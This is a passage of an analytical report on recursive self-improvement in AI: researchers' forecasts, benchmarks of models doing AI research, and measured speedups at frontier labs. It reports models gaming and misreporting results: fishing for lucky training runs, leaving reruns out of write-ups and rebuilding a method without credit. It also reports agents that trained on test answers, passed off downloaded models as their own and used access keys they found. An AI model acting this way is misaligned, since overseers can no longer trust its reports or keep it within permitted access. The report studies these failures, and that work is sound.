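His forecast has moved closer to the early camp's than his general position suggests. In March he wrote that language models would not take jobs from top AI researchers any time soon. In October he found it reasonable to expect pretraining research to be automated in two to three years, at least for choosing network designs and data for the current kind of model. He still didn't expect general superintelligence to follow, because he thought the gains would come mainly from cheaper and faster engineering, which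 wouldn't change the models much in nature. In *Where I stand on RSI* he quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who expects people predicting an explosion within a few years to be "directionally correct" but "factually wrong", and expects no superintelligence for at least eight years.

In the debate with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted on 27 November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued more narrowly that there was too little evidence for a "software-only singularity". This is an intelligence explosion with a fixed number of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. The self-improvement loop would have to run for many orders of magnitude before it slowed down, and could produce ten years of progress in six months. He gives this a 10–20% chance over three years. According to Patel's summary, Erdil puts the odds of AI that outdoes every human expert before 2029 at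 around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo replied that companies are close to automating all of AI research, and that this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He argued that progress would then probably accelerate a great deal, and that AI's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would disappear fairly quickly. But those weaknesses may be what prevents AI from taking over research, in which case the loop could not start until they were solved some other way. Erdil's argument is also limited, because a lack of strong evidence for a fast loop is not evidence against one. His 20% still leaves a substantial chance that Kokotajlo is right, and both men think the world needs a plan for that case.

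Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, reached a similar judgement from figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic. He told Lambert in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (2026) that these were not strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration. He was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, was doubling every month. The researchers were probably getting a lot out of it, but some may just have switched from ChatGPT. Denain was speaking in September, before METR's assessment of Anthropic provided better evidence for those who expect recursive self-improvement to begin early.

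Salvaggio's question about the "self" also applies here. If the self is a whole company, as it is at present, then successful companies have always improved themselves, and nothing guarantees that the improvement speeds up. The early camp can answer that progress that keeps accelerating with the same staff and the same chips would be just as hard to control whatever people called it. However, the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes is evidence of a company using a tool, and showing that a machine is improving itself takes a further argument. Salvaggio also notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

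Other delays would come from outside the AI companies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Anthropic agrees that even very fast AI progress can't bring an election forward or reveal in a week what a drug does over decades. These delays would give workers and institutions some time, but they would do little about an accident inside an AI company, which doesn't depend on slow processes outside it.

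### What AI researchers told interviewers

Opinion among AI researchers depends a good deal on where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether and how AI would automate AI research, how companies would use and release such systems, and what the risks and remedies were.

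Seventeen people described roughly the same path, from coding assistants to systems that handle parts of a project and then to systems that run whole research cycles. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

Fifteen people distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them said the problem was telling good ideas from bad, since AI can already produce any number of ideas. A doctoral student said this might be hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which. The student added that AI models tend to learn what is typical rather than what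 is exceptional.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. People with experience inside the companies had seen earlier objections to AI progress turn out to be wrong, and some thought academics were out of touch. More sceptical interviewees replied that companies have investors to impress. Company researchers said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the frontier companies, and an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". All of this can be true at once, so the number of people on either side is weak evidence about who is right.

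The study is more useful as a collection of reasons than as a poll. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven agreed to be interviewed. They found some participants through papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal contacts, including from an AI safety training programme, so it is not surprising that 20 of the 25 placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviews are also more than a year old. One participant guessed that a 40-hour time horizon was about five doublings away, but at the pace METR reported in November 2026, public models would reach it around January 2027.

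One professor expected that once AI could run the full research cycle, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". If so, human direction could end while people were still better at directing research, because a company may value a slightly worse decision made in seconds more than a good one that takes a week. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) recommends instead that developers build AI to do research with people, to avoid the dangers of autonomous self-improvement. This is advice, and a company that follows it needs some assurance that its rivals will too.

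### The forecasts side by side

| Who | Event predicted | Date or probability | Month stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI research fully automated | 2027, slightly more likely than not | November 2026 |
| Clark | An AI system able to build its successor unaided | 60% or more by the end of 2028 | May 2026 |
| Patel | AI equals the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years | November 2026 |
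| Patel | AI equals the best experts in every field | By 2030 | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | AI does most of the development work while people set directions | Likely, no date | June 2026 |
| Schulman | AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive | About 2 years | September 2026 |
| Schulman | AI surpasses top experts at all work done on computers | 3–4 years | September 2026 |
| Lambert | Pretraining research automated for the current kind of model | 2–3 years | October 2026 |
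| O'Neill | AI surpasses top experts at all work done on computers | 5–10 years | September 2026 |
| Ngo | Superintelligence | Not within 8 years | September 2026 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | November 2026 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | November 2026 |

Several people from different camps give similar dates. Schulman's date for AI that surpasses top experts is about the same as Patel's. Lambert expects pretraining research to be automated at about the time Clark expects a system that could build its successor.

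The camps disagree first about whether AI will learn to choose good research directions as well as follow them. Lambert says he would change his mind if AI made foundational breakthroughs of its own. They also disagree about how much AI really speeds up work, because it can do most of the tasks in a company without making the company much faster. Denain would treat a jump in the efficiency gains that pretraining teams measure internally as an early warning, but outsiders rarely see those numbers. Finally, they disagree about whether gains compound. Kokotajlo expects each improvement to bring the next one sooner, whereas Lambert thinks AI's help will mostly go into keeping progress at its present pace as each further step takes more resources.

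## What current models can and cannot do in AI research

Nobody has shown an existing model starting recursive self-improvement by itself. In experiments from 2026, models beat skilled people at some of the work involved but failed at other parts, even with thousands of dollars to spend.

To start recursive self-improvement alone, a model must supply the ideas, judgement and repairs itself, though people can supply the compute. Epoch AI lists more than sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Five broader requirements are enough to show where current models fall short.

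| Requirement | What the model must do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a promising question | Find an idea that would make the next model better | Partly met: models propose sensible ideas but often pursue the weaker ones |
| Design and run experiments | Plan the tests, write the code, fix what breaks | Met for well-specified experiments, partly met for open-ended ones |
| Judge the results | Tell a real gain from noise, and know when to start again | Unmet |
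| Train a successor | Turn the findings into a model that is better at AI research | Partly met for small models, unmet at the frontier |
| Continue without human rescue | Keep going for months with nobody correcting its course | Unmet, though models manage days of engineering alone |

Research & Development World reported that METR (2026) could not get a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it evaluated the model in June, but concluded that the model does not enable fully automated AI research. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's warning levels for AI research as not reached. These assessments cover only those two models, and developers have stronger models that they have not released.

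### Speeding up a fixed task

Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original tests for correctness. It repeatedly rewrites and times the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

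Anthropic calls this superhuman, which seems fair for such a narrow task. But the size of the speedup depends on how wasteful the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speedup of real training. A frontier developer has presumably already removed most of the waste from its own training code. The speedup is useful for comparing models, which improved very fast on this task in under a year.

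OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test, in which the model gets one H100, a powerful AI chip, and must cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of quality. Its score is the fraction of the training time it removes. The best human solution scores 72.38%, a 3.6-fold speedup. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that success at this scale does not show that a model could plan and operate a frontier training run.

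OpenAI also tested Astra on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Some of the tasks require the model to find misbehaviour in another model without any hint of what to look for. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41, well above Sol but below the score that OpenAI would treat as a sign of "High" capability in AI self-improvement. An assistant that fixes three-quarters of a company's hard bugs is very valuable, because staff can deal with the other nine. A model working alone would have to find a way around those nine, and a bug it didn't notice could spoil every later result.

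### Open problems with a score

Anthropic's automated safety-research project, published in April 2026, gave Claude agents more freedom. They worked on the question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weak supervisor's own performance set a floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers set a ceiling. The score was the share of the gap that a method closed:

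(method's performance − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the AI agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

The agents had around ten times as many working hours as the two people, so the comparison favored the agents. But a developer can buy agent hours at about $22 each and run them in parallel, which it can't do with researchers. Two other limits are more serious. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An improvement that works only on small models is of little use for building a successor.

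Epoch AI's InnovationEval is a harder test of whether models can invent a training method as good as one that people recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

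On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods that it had access to. The method also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed. Owen and Bye found that Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models then reran nearly identical training runs, so that luck would make a useless method look better. Results vary from run to run, so if a method with no effect is tried ten times, the best result will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true one. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up omitted its reruns. Epoch AI's staff caught this by checking the work,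 but in a loop without people, the next round of research would start from gains that did not exist.

The models lacked more than ideas. Fable 5 did not fully match SDPO even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, had probably seen the paper in training, but they did not fully match SDPO either. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad experiments.

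This is one task with a high standard for success. SDPO is a published success, and most human researchers given the same chips and instructions would not have invented it either, so the test does not show that the models are worse than an ordinary researcher. But a model that has to drive progress alone needs successes like SDPO from time to time, and a person who had the finished paper would expect to be able to reproduce it.

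### Choosing a direction and judging results

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement directly. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were using Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour. For each of these moments, various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

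Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher's choice could have been better. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If *w* is the share of a researcher's decisions that are weak ones, the model would win half of all the comparisons when

0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*) = 0.5

which gives *w* = 0.68. By this rough measure, handing the decisions to the model would pay only if the researcher was going wrong about two times in three. Neither set is a random sample, and a Claude judging other Claudes may have its own biases. Still, the numbers describe a useful adviser for a researcher who is stuck, and a poor replacement for one who isn't. There is other evidence in the models' favour, since Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI sometimes predicted better than people which research ideas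 would succeed.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on complete research projects. It uses a method called shadow evaluation, in which an AI agent tries to answer the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and that paper's authors grade the answer as they would a conference submission. The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data meets data unlike the data it has learned from. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, AI chips and full access to the web.

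The authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' initial hypotheses were also much like those of the human authors.

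The agents went wrong when they tested those hypotheses. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, tried it on small datasets they had picked or made up, and dropped it when the result was poor. Small experiments are very likely to miss a real effect. Suppose an idea adds 2 points to a score that varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points. Three runs with the idea and three without have about a 13% chance of giving a statistically significant result. An 80% chance would take about 35 runs of each. If an agent drops every idea that fails the smaller test, it will throw away most of its good ones. Because it tries its best ideas first, it will end up working on weaker ones.

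The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. One of these, a separate agent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human authors later criticized. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, when they should have changed the experiments. They finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

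Kirgis and colleagues think it may be good news for future models that the AI reviewers rejected two bad papers, since an AI that reliably recognises bad research could help train another to do better research. But without a good paper for comparison, they can't yet tell whether the reviewers recognised the flaws or would have rejected any paper.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Conference reviewing is also erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. But scores of 1 and 2 are far from the borderline, and nearly all the same failures recurred when one project was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant faking of results. Their agents tended to drop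 impressive claims and report negative findings instead, perhaps because they had no single number to inflate.

Later tests have not overturned the summer result, although developers have released better models since then. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports a November 2026 benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges, which gave agents 12 hours and required them to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell short of the target. This is consistent with METR's finding, also from November, that the models it tested designed no useful AI evaluations.

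### Why a fixed goal is easier

Models do best when a computer can score each attempt quickly, cheaply and precisely. Under those conditions a model doesn't need good judgement. If only one change in a hundred makes a program faster, a model that tries a thousand changes will find about ten that do. It can identify them by timing the program after each change, then keep each improvement and build on it.

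Some narrow kinds of self-improvement already work like this. Kirgis and colleagues list the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents that modify their own code and retains them according to their scores on programming benchmarks. Its goal and parts of its search process are fixed, so it can get much better at the benchmarks without having to judge whether they are the right ones.

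Training strengthens models' ability to improve measurable results, because developers can automatically reward faster code or a higher benchmark score, but not a good choice of research question. Open-ended research requires deciding what would count as an answer, and an agent can always make the work easier by settling for a less interesting question.

InnovationEval complicates this explanation, because it also had a fixed goal. The models knew which scores to raise and still failed. The difference is probably in how much compute the feedback takes and how reliable it is. Timing a program takes little compute and gives nearly the same answer each time, whereas testing a training method takes a whole training run and gives a noisy result. Even 3,000 chip-hours allow only a limited number of attempts. A method like SDPO may also not be reachable through small changes that each help a little,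 and a low score may not show what to try next.

How much this matters for recursive self-improvement depends on how much of AI development is the "meat and potatoes" engineering that Clark describes. If most of it is, a model with mediocre judgement and a great deal of compute might keep improving its successors for some time. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. Either way, someone has to decide which score measures "a better AI researcher", and a model that optimised the wrong score for several generations could produce successors that did very well on the test but were no better at research.

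### Training a successor

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could carry out post-training from start to finish. Each agent got a small base model, a benchmark to improve it on, ten hours on one H100 and internet access, but no starter code or training data. The full test covered four base models and seven benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding, science and medical advice.

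The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the base models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions that the models' own developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. The base models scored 18.1% when Rank and colleagues included worked examples in the prompt, so about two-thirds of the agent's improvement was available without training.

AI agents sometimes beat a developer's own staff at training a model for a single skill. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google was training for many skills and the agent for only one, but the result is still remarkable for ten hours on one chip, since official post-training takes thousands of chip-hours. However, a successor that could take over AI research would need a wide range of abilities at once, and the agents' average scores were far lower than their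 best ones.

In one representative recorded run, Claude Opus 4.5 was training a model to write code and started with about 203,000 examples. Training timed out after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. A rough estimate of the training time at the start would have prevented this mistake, but the agent recovered well. It cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, repaired a missing file and finished with a slightly larger training run. The trained model's score rose from 0 to 37.3%, at a cost of $4.62 in model usage.

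Other agents cheated. Some trained on the test questions, some downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own work, and some generated training data without permission, using access keys they found.

These results are from March 2026, and scores were rising fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored only 9.9%. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several later systems that improved on these results by giving agents more structure, such as separate stages for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo itself generates many post-training tasks for training models in this work. It looks like AI will soon master post-training small models, because anyone can check the result, but so far people have designed much of the structure that helps.

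The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol, given a short prompt, found the training settings, selected the chips and ran the post-training script for Luna. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, although Kirgis and colleagues note that the company left it out of the model's 81-page system card. This is good evidence that a model can operate a developer's real training infrastructure, but much weaker evidence that a model can build its own successor, because Luna is smaller than Sol and running a company's post-training script is easier than inventing a better way to train. Pretraining a new frontier model would be a far larger job, and no public result shows an AI system doing it alone.

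### Continuing without rescue

A frontier model takes months to build, but the longest of these experiments gave agents six days. Even in those six days, Kirgis and colleagues had to step in three times. They fixed a fault in the agent software, which the agents could not have been expected to repair. They gave the agents another day after both had prepared to submit papers that their own reviewer rejected. They also asked for a rewrite because the text was almost impossible to follow.

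The extra day is the most informative of the three. The agents had been ready to stop even though they had listed more experiments that might improve their papers. When they got more time, they ran more experiments, but the papers still fell below the agents' own standard. The agents had also forgotten or ignored instructions, including the page limit, and the conference would have rejected both papers without review for breaking that limit alone.

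People normally step in like this without thinking of it as research. A supervisor notices that a student has been polishing a hopeless paper for three days, or asks why half the budget is unspent. Current agents are much better at repairing a crashed machine, which produces an error message, than at fixing a bad plan, which doesn't. Over months, bad plans would matter more, because later experiments depend on earlier decisions.

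### What would show that a model could start the loop

A convincing test of recursive self-improvement would cover at least two generations. A developer would give a model a fixed amount of compute, instruct it to build a better AI researcher, and then leave it alone. The successor and the original would work on research problems new to both, with equal budgets, and the successor would have to do clearly better. The successor would then have to build a model better than itself in the same way. One generation would not be enough, because the first model might only have removed inefficiencies that people had left, as in Anthropic's speed test.

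Documented failures suggest some precautions. To rule out luck, the testers would have to count every training run, including those the model left out of its report. They would have to keep the model from accessing finished models and test answers. They would also need to record every human intervention, since a small hint at the right moment can replace a week of searching.

A team could try this with small models fairly soon, and it would be a stronger version of the demonstration Clark expects. Success would prove that the loop is possible in principle, but not that the same model could do the work at the frontier.

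More modest results would also be informative, such as an agent inventing methods as good as SDPO on several problems without having seen the answers, or a single post-trained model matching the official version on all seven PostTrainBench benchmarks at once. Research papers good enough for the original authors to accept would be the best sign of improved judgement, particularly if the agents had abandoned a bad first plan on their own. Outsiders can run all of these tests on models they have access to, but only a frontier developer could afford the two-generation test at the frontier.

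## How much AI is already speeding up the companies that build it

AI companies use their own models for research every day, so they can try to measure how much faster their work has become. The published figures range from about 2 times to about 12 times, and they differ mostly because they measure different things.

| Quantity | How people measure it | Figure for Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
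| Code | How much code an engineer adds to the company's codebase each day | 8 times the earlier amount |
| Output per researcher | Staff estimates of how much more they get done with AI | 4 times (median) |
| Growth in model capability | How fast new models' scores rise on a combined index of benchmarks | About 2 times the earlier pace |

The gain shrinks from row to row because writing code is only part of a researcher's job, and researchers' work is only part of what makes models better.

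### From more code to more research

Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were adding eight times as much code a day as before. Claude wrote more than 80% of it, up from a few per cent before the coding agent Claude Code launched in February 2025. The Decoder pointed out that it is unclear how much real productivity these figures reflect. AI may write longer code than a person would, and people ask it for things they would never have bothered to write by hand.

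Even when all the code is useful, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster research as a whole can go, which is known as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI does 80 hours of that work ten times faster. The project then takes 28 hours, 8 for the AI's part and 20 for the rest, a speedup of about 3.6 times. If AI did its part a hundred times faster, the project would take 20.8 hours, a speedup of 4.8 times. But if AI did 95 hours of the work ten times faster, the project would take 14.5 hours, a speedup of 6.9 times. Once AI is fast, a company gains more by finding new tasks for it than by making it even faster.

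This calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but the mix changes when code becomes easier to produce. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculated how much a researcher's total output would rise with eight times as much code. If each line is as good as before, output more than doubles in every model in the analysis. In one common kind of economic model, output rises with the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is half the work, eight times the code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If coding is a third of the work, output doubles.

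Others at METR disagree with the conclusion, which depends heavily on the extra code being as valuable as the old. One reader replied to Kwa that a team might use the extra code to test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

Anthropic also surveyed 130 of its staff, whose median estimate was that AI multiplied their output by four. Such estimates are hard to verify because nobody sees how long the same work would have taken without AI. In METR's early-2025 study of software developers, tasks took 19% longer when developers used AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR believes that AI had probably begun to save developers time by early 2026, but its follow-up study gave only very weak evidence of how much (METR, 2026). METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several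 agents at once.

METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in its review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and concluded that the answers gave little information about the overall level of risk. Questions about speed also don't always capture how much a company benefits, so METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its own survey. If a researcher makes a chart in ten minutes instead of a day, the company gains little if nobody needed the chart.

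Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated in April that a true fourfold gain in employee productivity would make AI progress about 1.75 times faster overall (*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*). He doubted that the gain was real and, according to Mowshowitz, expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, relies less on staff opinion. It reports that the share of work AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. By Amdahl's law, if AI did that 26% instantly and everything else stayed the same, the work as a whole would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. So if the pace of Anthropic's progress really has doubled, much of the gain must come from people working faster with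 AI on the other 74%.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, gives more detail about daily work but no estimate of the overall speedup. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. Agents' total running time was less than people's working time until June, but by mid-August it was 3.1 times as much, counted in eight-hour days.

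An agent's hour isn't yet worth as much as a person's. If it were, the research organisation would have had about four times its human labour. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what the agents produced.

OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But its compute had grown a lot over the same period, and extra chips alone would allow more experiments. More convincing evidence is that fewer researchers were going to the office hours that several teams held for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. AI has made broken experiments less of an obstacle to research, though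 it is hard to express that benefit as a percentage.

OpenAI believes it has met its goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. It uses "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It thinks agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these numbers because the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

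### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the third quantity, growth in model capability, comes from METR. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw Anthropic's own analyses of its speedup and forecasts for a future model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free model usage, most of which went on data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, so it depended on Anthropic for much of its data.

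Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends heavily on how METR does the analysis, and other reasonable choices gave accelerations of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR thought this difference might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

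Including the scores of newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one can still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models' scores make that hard to argue, so some of the most important data points come from models that outsiders cannot test.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers whether a burst of fast progress could have causes other than AI speeding up research, such as a fluke, a company catching up with its rivals, or a one-off jump in compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but accepts that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It also warns that models are nearing the top of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.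 The index covers well-specified tasks, where models do best, so even a true doubling on it could mean a smaller gain on work that is hard to check.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls that figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share means that AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". If that is right, Anthropic doubled its pace while people still directed the most important work.

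Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better the training methods have become), and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR said that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The redactions make the 80% harder to check than the doubling, because METR could at least publish the results from the index, while Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted its reasons for crediting AI.

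METR also disclosed possible sources of bias. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. But Mowshowitz says its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed. Most likely, Anthropic has sped up and AI is a large part of the reason, but it is unclear whether the true factor is nearer 1.3 or 3.

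### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra argues that a doubling of AI progress, though smaller than staff estimates of 4 times, implies a larger speedup in software. AI capability depends on training compute and software quality, and researchers can improve only the software. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. To get from two units to four while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three. By this reasoning, Cotra estimates that a doubling requires software to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

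The second step is from software to labour. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the software speedup, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months researchers need still more help to keep up the pace. Cotra estimates that the total increase is roughly 10 times, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times. Cotra's figure means it is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes. That is more than a ten-person team would provide, because ten people get in one another's way.

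The match between this number and the staff reports is weaker support than it seems, because people estimate their own speed poorly. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic's compute for experiments stayed on its earlier trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did not. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but research also requires compute for experiments. If AI lets researchers try three times as many ideas, the company has a strong reason to triple the compute for testing them. In Cotra's formula, software would then improve three times as fast with three times the labour, instead of the nine times needed if experiment compute had stayed on trend.

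Tadepalli uses a similar formula proposed by Greenblatt, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute has an exponent of 0.45. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup. That would cut AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to 44%, and AI's help alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.4 times what it was before.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than its accounts, so the argument gives good reason to doubt the 80% but doesn't provide a figure to replace it. Figures from OpenAI suggest that a company could move compute that fast, at least within research. When OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run in August, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and increased use on other models offset about 85% of the drop.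 Taking chips from paying customers would be a harder decision.

METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. Anthropic might never have wanted the extra experiments without AI to write them, and in that sense AI would have caused the whole acceleration. But an estimate of how fast Anthropic could go with a fixed supply of compute should exclude the effect of the extra chips. That estimate is the relevant one for self-sustaining acceleration, which also depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

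### The August risk report and Anthropic's interests

Anthropic's public estimate was lower than METR's. In its August risk report, the company reported a considerable speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. According to Cotra, the company said in its share sale filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

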